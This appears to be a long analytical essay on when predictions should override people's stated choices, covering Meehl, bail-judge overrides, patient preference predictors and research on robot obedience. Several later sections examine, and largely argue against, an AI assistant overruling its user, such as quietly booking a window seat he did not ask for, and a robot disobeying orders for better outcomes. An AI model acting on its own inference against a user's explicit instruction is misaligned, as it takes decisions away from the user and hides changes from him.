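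Meehl's explanation was that people are bad at adding things up in their heads. At a supermarket checkout, the cashier adds up the prices rather than guessing the total by looking at the shopping. According to Camerer, clinicians were often good at noticing which facts mattered but didn't combine them consistently.

Meehl also described a situation in which we should clearly ignore the formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula may have been right about him for years, but it doesn't account for the injury. This is a broken-leg case, where a rare fact missing from a model's data makes its usually good prediction wrong.

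He thought such cases were rare in his own profession. Wikipedia's article *Paul Meehl* gives his reasons: a broken leg is an objective fact, a doctor can confirm it with near certainty, and it almost always keeps people at home. A therapist's impression that a patient "seems more settled this week" has none of these advantages. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they spoil more predictions than they improve.

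One reason may be that extra detail makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Camerer describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real man in four stages and answered 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality after each stage. Guessing would have got 20% right. The participants got 26% right after the first few sentences and 28% after five pages, but their estimates of their accuracy rose from 33% to 53%.

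### When judges and doctors override an algorithm

American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In some places, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, then recommends release or detention. The judge can override the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city.

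A strict judge releases so few people that she will see little misconduct even if she chooses them badly. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. It also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This was possible because cases reached judges almost at random, so lenient judges released many people like those whom strict judges detained.

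The judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by deciding at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it lacked. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to things like mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, which had no detectable effect on misconduct.

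Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often override recommendations end up with worse hires, and many doctors depart from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in ways that are no better than random. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

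People may also follow or override an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. That motive doesn't apply to a traveller choosing his own seat, because he doesn't have to answer to anyone for his choice.

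A more important difference between the user and the judges is that the judges were predicting what somebody else would do. The user is like the professor in Meehl's story, who was the first to know about his broken leg. He doesn't need a clinician's skill to spot the exception. His new facts are often ordinary: he has hurt his knee, a vegetarian is coming to dinner, or his meeting has moved across town and the usual hotel is now too far away. A model that has only his purchases won't have these facts unless he mentions them, and he may well ask for an aisle seat or lentils without explaining why.

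### Weighing a request against a prediction

Suppose the assistant's model gives a 90% chance that the traveller wants the window, and he then asks for the aisle. People sometimes say the wrong thing. He may mix up the two words, or his phone may mishear him. Suppose this happens 2% of the time, whichever seat he wants. In 1,000 requests like this one, we would expect:

| | Wants the aisle | Wants the window | Total |
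|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the aisle | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Asks for the window | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The request and the prediction disagree in 116 cases, and the traveller is right in 98 of them. The probability that he wants the aisle is therefore 98 ÷ 116, or 0.845. The same calculation with probabilities is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

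(0.1 × 0.98) ÷ (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.845

The answer changes if his statement is less reliable. If people ask for the wrong seat 20% of the time, 80 of the 100 who want the aisle will ask for it, but so will 180 of the 900 who want the window. The probability that he wants the aisle is then only 80 ÷ 260, or 0.31, so the window remains the better guess.

To find the dividing line, call the model's error rate *m* and the statement's error rate *e*, and suppose that the two kinds of error are independent and that the statement is equally likely to be wrong whichever seat he wants. There are two ways for them to disagree:

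- The model is wrong and the traveller is right, with probability *m*(1 − *e*).
- The traveller is wrong and the model is right, with probability *e*(1 − *m*).

His statement is more likely to be right when *m*(1 − *e*) is greater than *e*(1 − *m*). Multiplying out gives *m* − *me* > *e* − *me*, which simplifies to *m* > *e*. So his statement is more likely to be right whenever its error rate is below the model's, which is 10% here.

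An assistant could easily go wrong by reasoning that its model is right 90% of the time and is therefore probably right now. Most of that 90% comes from the 884 cases where the traveller asks for the window, as predicted, and the assistant has nothing to decide. In the 116 cases where it has to choose between the two, the model is right only 18 times, or about 16%. The traveller's 98% also overstates how far to trust him in a disagreement, where he is right about 84% of the time. (The better choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be, which these numbers leave out.)

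The rule gives an odd result for people with very regular habits. Suppose the model gives the window a probability of 0.99 and a man asks for the aisle. A 2% error rate is no longer low enough, and the probability that he wants the aisle is only 0.33. Yet a man who has booked the window 99 times out of 100 and now asks for an aisle surely means it. The problem is probably the assumption that he is equally likely to slip in either direction. People tend to slip toward their habits, so a man used to saying "window" will seldom say "aisle" by accident. If he does so only once in every 500 times that he wants the window, the probability that he wants the aisle rises to 0.83.

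### When both make the same mistake

The traveller and the model may also make the same mistakes. He might ask for the window seat out of habit, forgetting his knee until he sits down, and the model would predict the window because of the same habit. He might also have seen the assistant's suggestion before answering, and people's answers tend to move towards a prediction they have just seen.

Suppose that he still makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 requests, but only on requests the model also gets wrong. The two then disagree 80 times, and he is right every time. They agree the other 920 times, and both choose the wrong seat in 20 of those, or 2.2%, compared with 2 in 884, or 0.2%, when their errors were independent. Shared errors therefore make his disagreement stronger evidence that the model is wrong, and his agreement weaker evidence that it is right.

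When a user and a prediction disagree about a choice between two options, one of them must be right, so whichever makes fewer mistakes on a set of requests is also right in most of the disagreements within it. This holds whether or not their errors are independent, but both error rates have to come from the same set of requests. A user's accuracy about seats is little evidence of his accuracy when he promises to go to the gym.

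Models can share errors too. If a travel site, a calendar app and an assistant all predict a window seat from the same nine bookings, their predictions are not three independent pieces of evidence.

### Testing whether a person adds information

An assistant's developers could test whether users' statements contain information that a model lacks. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because a person can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such information and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut.

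In one study, doctors decided whether to admit each patient to hospital. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates a patient's risk from nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who went on to need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital within the study's limits, or sent home one who didn't. The doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed to stay. A rule with a much higher cut-off was right 79% of the time, but it missed about a quarter of those patients, so it wasn't clearly better.

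The test works by finding pairs of patients who look the same to the score:

1. Match patients who have identical values for all nine facts.
2. Swap the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, so that each patient in the pair gets the other's decision.
3. Count the mistakes, and repeat many times.

If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, swapping their decisions for two patients who match on those facts is as likely to help as to hurt. Among 1,000 such pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and only 2 would have made them better. That is very unlikely to be chance, so the doctors must have been using other information. They may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and a patient's records may too, but a doctor can ask the patient.

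This is probably the closest medical parallel to a user who mentions a sore knee. A developer could run a similar test on pairs of travellers who get the same prediction from the model but ask for different seats. The developer would need to check the requests against something other than the booking, such as whether people later changed seats or said they were comfortable. If the assistant books whatever people ask for, the booking will match the request even when someone misspoke.

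Researchers can also test whether a person knows something a model leaves out by adding the person's forecast to the model's and measuring whether the predictions improve, as they did when film-lovers' guesses were added to the machines' forecasts. Camerer describes a 1990 study by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch in which the average of managers' and a statistical model's forecasts predicted sales substantially better than the model alone. The part of the managers' forecasts that a model couldn't reproduce had a correlation of about 0.30 with actual sales.

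A person may add information only in certain cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) looks for cases that algorithms can't tell apart and tests whether people can. The study compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays, some of which showed a partly or fully collapsed lung. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists. Overall, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better.

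All eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). The algorithms couldn't distinguish between these patients, but the radiologists could to some extent, correctly clearing between 19% and 48% of those whose lungs were fine. The researchers conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these X-rays.

That depends on the measure, a kind of correlation that is zero for any forecaster who gives everyone the same answer, even if that answer is usually right. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the algorithms, which said "yes" for every patient, were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. When they contradicted the algorithms by saying "no", they were right in 18 of 35 cases, 20 of 49 and 8 of 15, respectively. Those rates are higher than the 28% of patients who had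 healthy lungs, so a radiologist's "no" was informative, but it was about as likely to be wrong as right.

The radiologists had only the X-ray, which the algorithms had too. A doctor who had also examined the patient might have done better. A user who contradicts a prediction is often like that doctor, because he has information the prediction left out.

### New facts and old promises

A statement is good evidence if the person would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. "Book me the aisle" meets this standard easily, because people who want the window rarely ask for the aisle. The request is good evidence even without a reason, though a reason can help the assistant with later bookings.

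A promise often adds little to a prediction based on the user's record. Suppose a man says most Januaries that he will run before work, and he has kept it up in one year out of five. If he says so in 95% of the years when he succeeds and 80% of the years when he doesn't, hearing it again raises his chance of success only from 20% to 23%. His record already includes years in which he felt just as sure. Saying "this time is different" also adds little if he said it last time. The crowd's bets on personal goals suggest that other people can also be too optimistic about whether someone will meet them.

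Suppose he says instead that a neighbour has agreed to run with him and will ring his doorbell at half past six. He might be able to say this in 30% of the years when he would succeed and 5% of those when he wouldn't. His chance of success then rises to 60%. The numbers are invented, but an arrangement he has never tried before is clearly better evidence than a feeling he has every year. (Even if he fails, he may still have wanted to run.)

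Some facts are new and true but make little difference. The less accurate bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Similarly, the runner may be excited about his new shoes, but he probably bought shoes before some of his earlier attempts too. To judge such a fact, an assistant could check how often it has changed the outcome for him or for other people. That works for shoes and knees, but some facts are too rare to have a record, and the assistant then has to rely mostly on common sense. For example, it doesn't need data on professors with broken legs to know that they don't go out much.

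Checking whether the user has mentioned a relevant new fact can matter more than knowing who is more accurate overall. Suppose a user and a model disagree on 180 requests and forecasts, and the user is right in 80 of them and the model in the other 100. The user mentions a relevant new fact in 50 of the disagreements, and he is right in 45 of those. He is right in only 35 of the other 130. Always believing the model would give the right answer 100 times. Believing the user when he mentions a relevant new fact, and the model otherwise, would give the right answer 140 times.

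New facts also go out of date. If the traveller's knee heals by the spring and the assistant has stored his correction only as "prefers the aisle", it will wrongly predict that he still wants an aisle seat. "Wants the aisle while his knee is sore" would be a more useful note, because it would give the assistant a reason to ask about his knee before booking the next flight.

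## What may a prediction do when the person cannot be asked?

An assistant can ask the traveller about his knee before it books his next flight, but when a patient is unconscious, somebody has to decide about a ventilator without knowing whether she wants one. According to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key decision when it is due. If acting on a predicted preference is ever justified, it should be justified for patients who can't be asked.

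Medical ethics has a widely accepted order for making decisions for patients who cannot be asked. Doctors and relatives should first follow what the patient said beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want and who should decide for her. Without such a statement, a relative usually tries to make the choice the patient would have made, which is called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about her for that, they choose what would be best for her.

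Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, split substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that matching her decision is the right thing to do. A machine might help answer the question, but a better answer would not be evidence for the moral claim.

### How often relatives get it right

Accounts of how well relatives predict patients' preferences differ widely. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that families and other surrogates misjudge the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases. The review *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* describes the decisions of estranged family, friends and court-appointed surrogates as "often no better than chance".

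*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those who had already discussed treatment with the patient.

The patients in these studies could still speak for themselves. *Substituted judgment*, for example, asked chronically ill elderly people whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia, then compared their answers with the views of their relatives and doctors. So the 68% measures how often a surrogate's guess matched what a patient said about an imagined illness. Nobody knows how often surrogates are right about patients who can't answer.

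A score of 68% can also be no better than chance. Suppose 80% of patients would want a treatment, and their relatives also say "yes" 80% of the time but have no idea which patients want it. Their answers will match the patients' in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If patients were evenly split, the same relatives would be right only half the time, and a score of 68% would show some knowledge of individual patients' wishes. Accuracy also varies with the subject. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study in which surrogates were right only a little over half the time about whether a patient would take part in research. "Two-thirds right" is therefore a better summary for treatment decisions, though some of that accuracy may come from knowing what most people want.

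### Predictions from surveys

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. For a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, it might show how many similar women said they would want intensive care.

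Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler suggested three roles for the prediction. It could help doctors and relatives discuss the case. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless a relative objects. Or it could be a strong default, which they follow unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Only the strong default would let a prediction prevail over a relative who simply disagreed.

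*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by a team that included the ethicists Starke and Jox, reports the first test of such a predictor built with machine learning. The team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the sort of data found in medical records, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

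The result is useful because even the demographic model beat people who shared a life with the person. But 70.6% is only slightly above the 68% in the older review, and the figure would mean less if most participants had wanted resuscitation.

The survey answers may also reflect mistaken beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated how many people survive resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers could correctly predict a man's stated preference for resuscitation even though he would have declined it had he known the odds.

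Hospital records may not show what patients wanted. In a post for BMJ, a team that tried to build a resuscitation predictor asked whether it should learn the instructions that patients had on file or the ones they would have wanted. If relatives chose many of the instructions on file, a model trained to predict them would also learn the relatives' mistakes.

### Predictions from the patient's own words

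Critics of Rid and Wendler's idea argued that predicting a patient's wishes from other people's answers fails to respect her, even if the prediction is right, because it leaves out her own reasons. Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and similar material. Doctors and relatives could consult this kind of digital twin about her treatment.

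No one has yet published a test of this predictor on patients' treatment choices. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), its inventors say they are still working on a detailed prototype and have not formally tested it. The Swiss team called its third model "personalized", but it used survey answers, not anything the participants had written.

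In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 sample answers about treatment choices and had it predict further ones. It was right 70.5% of the time in the main experiment. In another, it was right 53% of the time with five sample answers and 64% with ten, and adding more helped little. A related test, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used synthetic data for 50 patients, each making 48 choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ, because the earlier data came from people with similar preferences.

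The other, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), is an experiment in Singapore in which 15 people trained an AI agent to make end-of-life decisions for them. They set their preferences, then worked through five scenarios with the agent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between people and the system, which sounds much better than what relatives achieve.

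However, Assistant Professor Choo, one of the researchers, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating the figure as a measure of success, since people may have gone along with an agreeable system. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a person's first choice and the person then accepted its reasoning. Relatives in the older studies had to guess without a chance to persuade the patient, so their percentage isn't comparable with the agent's.

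### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised predictor would be of little use even if someone built it. Suppose a patient once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator. The family can read the message, so they don't need a model to imitate it. Fine-tuning would also discard the message's context, such as when she wrote it and whether she was joking.

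If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still give an answer, probably in her style, but the content will come from patterns in other people's writing. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. If it predicts that a patient with those habits would refuse, it may be right, but the prediction is not based on her reasons. Her family could not tell this answer from one that drew on her own views.

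Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever instead. It would search the patient's writings, quote the relevant passages with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against a treatment. The relatives would then decide with the doctors.

Her argument works well for one clear statement, but a patient's writings may contain only hints. Suppose 30% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, and a woman made five remarks over ten years about dreading dependence on others. Suppose also that each remark is twice as likely from someone who would refuse as from someone who would not. If the remarks are independent, each one doubles the odds of refusal, so all five multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability from 30% to 93%. No single remark is decisive, and a family reading all five might not realise how strong the combined evidence is. People are generally worse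 than formulas at combining evidence, as Meehl found with clinicians, so a model could be useful even when the family has access to the same writings.

The dates matter just as much, though. If she made all five remarks in the week after her mother's funeral, they may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and the probability of refusal rises only to about 46%. A fine-tuned model that had lost the dates could easily treat them as five independent pieces. The best tool might therefore quote the remarks, as Marchegiani wants, and also estimate how strongly they suggest she would refuse. Relatives could then challenge the estimate if they knew she had been joking.

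When a patient's writings contain nothing relevant, somebody still has to guess, and the Swiss demographic model was more accurate than people's partners. "Unhelpful" is therefore too strong as a claim about accuracy. Marchegiani's better point is that without relevant writings, the personalised predictor would rely on general patterns, as Rid and Wendler's does, but its output would appear to reflect the patient's own views. It then makes more sense to use the survey-based predictor, whose answers are openly based on survey data.

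A patient could also decide for herself whether general patterns are good enough. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. If a woman has asked for this in advance, using the predictor follows her wishes about how to decide, even though the prediction itself comes from other people's answers. (A survey of other people can't give that permission for her.)

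Earp and colleagues reply to their critics that relatives also make mistakes and are swayed by how a question is framed, so the fair test is whether a predictor does better than relatives do. They propose asking people who can still make decisions what they would want in various scenarios, then comparing the answers with guesses from relatives and from the predictor. They also suggest studying people close to losing capacity and asking those who recover. No test can settle the matter completely, because even a recovered patient may give a different answer from the one she would have given before.

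This is a good argument for building a prototype, but not yet for using one. Earp and colleagues cite the AI twins built by Park and colleagues as evidence that it would work. The twins' 85% accuracy was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Marchegiani points out that the twins were prompted with an interview transcript, which is quite different from fine-tuning a model on years of someone's emails.

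### When patients change their minds

Patients' treatment preferences also change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of people's preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time. If this holds for a yes-or-no question about resuscitation, a directive written some years ago would match the patient's present wish 70% of the time. A predictor that matches the patient's old answer 70% of the time would match the present wish in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, provided its errors are unrelated to whether the patient has changed their mind.

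The predictor may do better than that if some of the changes are noise, such as an answer the patient gave in low spirits. But other changes are real. A man who always said he would hate dialysis may find after six months that he can live with it, and nothing he wrote beforehand would show this. One recent conversation might reveal the change, while more data from the earlier years wouldn't help much.

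In the Singapore experiment, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference setting during the five rounds of a single session. One lowered two settings from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario and explained that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". Some of these changes were attempts to steer the agent rather than changes of mind, but a new scenario can evidently bring up considerations that a form leaves out.

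Wilkinson and colleagues describe the case of Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant drew wide attention in 2008. She later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. A predictor trained on her earlier statements might have correctly predicted her refusal but not her later consent. Her doctors didn't need a predictor, because she could tell them what she wanted. An unconscious patient can't correct an outdated prediction, so relatives and doctors should be more cautious about it the older its data are.

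### Helping people choose while they can

Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into helping people state their wishes before they lose capacity. A written directive is usually better evidence than a prediction, because it records a preference that the patient actually formed. They also draw on an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that a patient who writes a directive is making a decision about her future care, as well as giving evidence of her wishes. A prediction that she would refuse a ventilator is only evidence. The traveller who asked for an aisle seat also made a decision.

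Many people never write a directive, and many directives are too vague for the decision that arises. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that programmes encouraging people to plan ahead have often had low uptake, but they hope that digital tools can make planning easier and help people revise their wishes later.

A predictor could also draft a directive for the person to edit and approve while she still can, a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that Earp and colleagues welcome. She could correct the prediction, and her approval would make it her own statement. But people may accept a draft because it sounds sensible. Choo similarly warns, in discussing the Singapore agent, that a system that supplies people's words also shapes what they say. It would be safer to ask for her own answers before showing her the draft.

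Even the inventors of the personalised predictor agree that an explicit directive should take priority over its predictions. Suppose a woman has written a directive refusing a ventilator if she is permanently unconscious, and a model gives an 80% chance that she would accept one. If she is permanently unconscious, the doctors should follow the directive. If she has pneumonia and will probably recover, the directive doesn't cover her case, and a prediction may help her relatives decide. If she wakes up and can understand the decision, the doctors should ask her.

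The medical case therefore supports using a prediction instead of someone else's guess when the patient has left no answer, but not using one to override what she has said. Like the Facebook study, the tests treated the person's own answer as correct, so they couldn't have shown that a prediction was more accurate than that answer.

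## Does predicting better entitle an assistant to overrule the user?

Doctors and relatives turn to a prediction about an unconscious patient because she can't answer them. The traveller can answer, and he has asked for the aisle. If his assistant books the window anyway because its model favours the window, it overrules him, which means that it acts on an inference about him against what he has said. The argument for doing this is short:

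1. An assistant should serve its user's preferences.
2. The assistant predicts those preferences more accurately than the user states them.
3. So when its prediction conflicts with what the user says, the assistant should follow its prediction.

### What the argument leaves out

Almost everyone would agree that an assistant should serve its user's preferences, but this can mean either doing what the user asks or bringing about whatever the user would like best. A gardener who cared only about the result might dig up a customer's gravel while she was at work, because he was sure she would be happier with a lawn.

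The assistant has to be more accurate about the same preferences it is supposed to serve. If those are considered preferences, no study seems to show that a machine predicts them better than people report them. Voting records predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts did, but that result concerns behaviour. MovieLens members predicted their own ratings better than the machines did. The assistant would also have to be right in most of the cases where it disagrees with the user, which is much harder than being right in most cases overall.

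Even if the assistant could do all this, it shouldn't necessarily act on its prediction. The argument for doing so also assumes that whoever best predicts a person's preferences should make that person's decisions. A waiter who is sure that a regular customer would prefer the steak, but still brings her the fish she ordered, doesn't accept this assumption. However, some work in computer science and political philosophy seems to support it.

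### A robot that does better by disobeying

The best formal argument for overruling the user comes from Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In each round of their model, a person orders an action from a list, and a robot carries out either that action or another one. Their shared goal is the outcome that suits the person best. She knows her preferences but sometimes orders the wrong action, and the robot has to learn her preferences from her orders.

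Each action has features, such as how quiet a hotel is and how close it is to a meeting. The person's preferences are the weights she gives to these features, and an action's value to her is the sum of each feature times its weight. Her chance of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value ÷ β), where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is close to 0, she almost always orders the best action, and if it is very large, she orders almost at random. β is usually set to 2. She then makes large mistakes less often than small ones. For example, given two hotels, she would order the better one 73% of the time if it was 2 units better and 95% of the time if it was 6 units better.

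An obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot uses all of a person's orders so far to estimate how much weight she gives to each feature of a choice, then does whatever is best according to that estimate. Suppose an inferring robot has learned that a woman gives quiet twice as much weight as closeness. She likes the photographs of the Station Hotel and orders a room there, although the Park Hotel also has a room free.

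| | Quiet | Closeness | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station Hotel (her order) | 3 | 3 | 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Park Hotel (the robot's choice) | 5 | 1 | 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 |

The robot gets her 2 units more by booking the Park Hotel than an obedient robot would have. Milli and colleagues call the average of such gains the autonomy advantage. They proved that a robot that draws the right inferences from a person's orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless she always orders the best action. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot eventually gains, though it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative. But it can gain only by sometimes disobeying, and once it has learned her weights, it obeys only the orders that are best for her.

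This is a good argument, because the robot doesn't impose anyone else's idea of what is good for her. It learned her weights from what she asked for, so in effect it relies on many of her orders instead of one. This reduces the noise, as averaging several of her answers to a question would.

However, the model assumes, as the argument for overruling must, that all that matters is how well the outcome suits her. If she placed a value of 3 units on having her order carried out, the robot would have gained her 2 units and lost her 3. The model also leaves out the trouble of checking every booking in case the robot has changed it.

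### The wheelchair and the hotel entrance

The proof also depends on the robot having a correct model of the person. Suppose the woman's father, who uses a wheelchair, is coming with her. Only the Station Hotel has a step-free entrance, which makes it worth 8 units more to her. The robot's model has no feature for entrances, so the robot still ranks the Park Hotel ahead by 11 to 9, although the Station Hotel is really ahead by 17 to 11. If the robot disobeys her now, she ends up 6 units worse off.

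A robot like this could be right in most disagreements and still leave her worse off. If it gains her 2 units in each of 70 disagreements and loses her 6 in each of 30, she gains 140 units and loses 180. This pattern is quite plausible because she seldom makes large mistakes, so the robot usually has little to gain by correcting her, while a feature missing from its model could be worth any amount to her.

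Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots with too few features sometimes did worse than an obedient robot would have. Robots with extra, irrelevant features still did better than an obedient robot, and they obeyed more often than they would have with the right list, probably because extra features give a robot more ways to explain an order. A robot that tracks only quiet and closeness has to treat the choice of the Station Hotel as a mistake, but one that also tracks entrances, lifts and breakfasts may be able to explain it.

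The researchers suggest a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is too short. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and records how often it would have disobeyed a person's first order. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of weights, so a robot that looks for the weights that best explain the order should nearly always agree with it. If the robot often disagrees, it is probably missing a feature and should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots that made this check did better than the others when they lacked features, and as well when they didn't.

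No assistant has a complete list of what matters to its user, and the traveller's sore knee is just the sort of thing a list leaves out. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should, for now, "err on the side of obedience". But they think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. Anyone who objects to overruling only because models leave things out should be ready to accept it when they leave out less. (The simulated people also made random mistakes. Real people make systematic ones, and a robot that misunderstood those could go wrong in other ways.)

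### Authority that serves the person under it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that a legitimate authority helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its main conditions:

- The person acts better on her own reasons by following the authority than by following her own judgement.
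- In the matter at hand, acting well on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
- The authority bases its directives on the reasons that apply to her.

A walker lost in fog, for example, has good reason to follow a mountain guide. She wants to get down safely, the guide is more likely to manage it, and her safety matters more here than finding her own way. On Raz's account, a legitimate directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons, so she should follow the guide even at turnings where she would have gone another way.

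Under Raz's theory, better prediction could give the traveller a reason to take the assistant's advice, or to let it choose his seats from now on, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to ignore his instruction. If he forgets his knee whenever he books a flight and regrets it every time, he would do better to leave his seats to the assistant, which seems to put it in the guide's position. But Raz's test concerns how well people act when they intend to follow an authority's directives, as the walker does with the guide. An assistant that quietly books the window gives the traveller no directive to follow, and he believes he has an aisle seat until he boards the plane.

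Raz also wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that this requirement conflicts with other parts of Raz's work, including his view of what governments may do for citizens who have false beliefs about the good. If the requirement stands, a user would need to be able to find out that the assistant predicts his preferences better than he states them, and few users have seen such a comparison.

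Some of Raz's critics go further and deny that knowing better gives anyone a right to obedience. A man who would retire richer by following a brilliant financial adviser may be foolish to buy a boat instead, but he does not wrong her by doing so.

Raz himself exempts matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Kirby explains that Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their projects and relationships. A woman who let an excellent matchmaking program pick her husband might get a better-suited man than she would have found, but she wouldn't have chosen him. The exemption protects decisions about marriage and work much more than the choice of an aeroplane seat, which people happily leave to others. Something else therefore has to explain what would be wrong with overruling the traveller.

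### Whose decision is it?

The best-known case against deciding for other people is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that nobody may use power over a person against his will except to prevent harm to others, a principle that *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) describes as "almost axiomatic in bioethics". One of Mill's reasons was that even an ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He was comparing people with officials and neighbours, who had no searchable records of a person's purchases. If a machine knew someone's circumstances better than that person did, this reason would no longer apply.

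That may take a long time, even in cases that look easy. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) discusses retirement saving. Workers save more when their company automatically enrols them in a pension plan, but one of them may do so by visiting her ageing parents less often. Her financial data would not show how much those visits are worth to her.

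Mill had another reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. He thought a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself.

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, the philosopher Daniel Groll (2012) explains more exactly how someone's word can settle a matter. He compares two patients who need a feeding tube and refuse the operation. Bob understands that the risks are small and the benefits large but doesn't think the operation is worth having. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks, and has wild suspicions about his doctor. Bob's doctor clearly shouldn't operate. The person who makes Carl's decisions might also say no, for example because forcing the operation on him would do more harm than good. In both cases, "he doesn't want it" could explain the decision not to operate.

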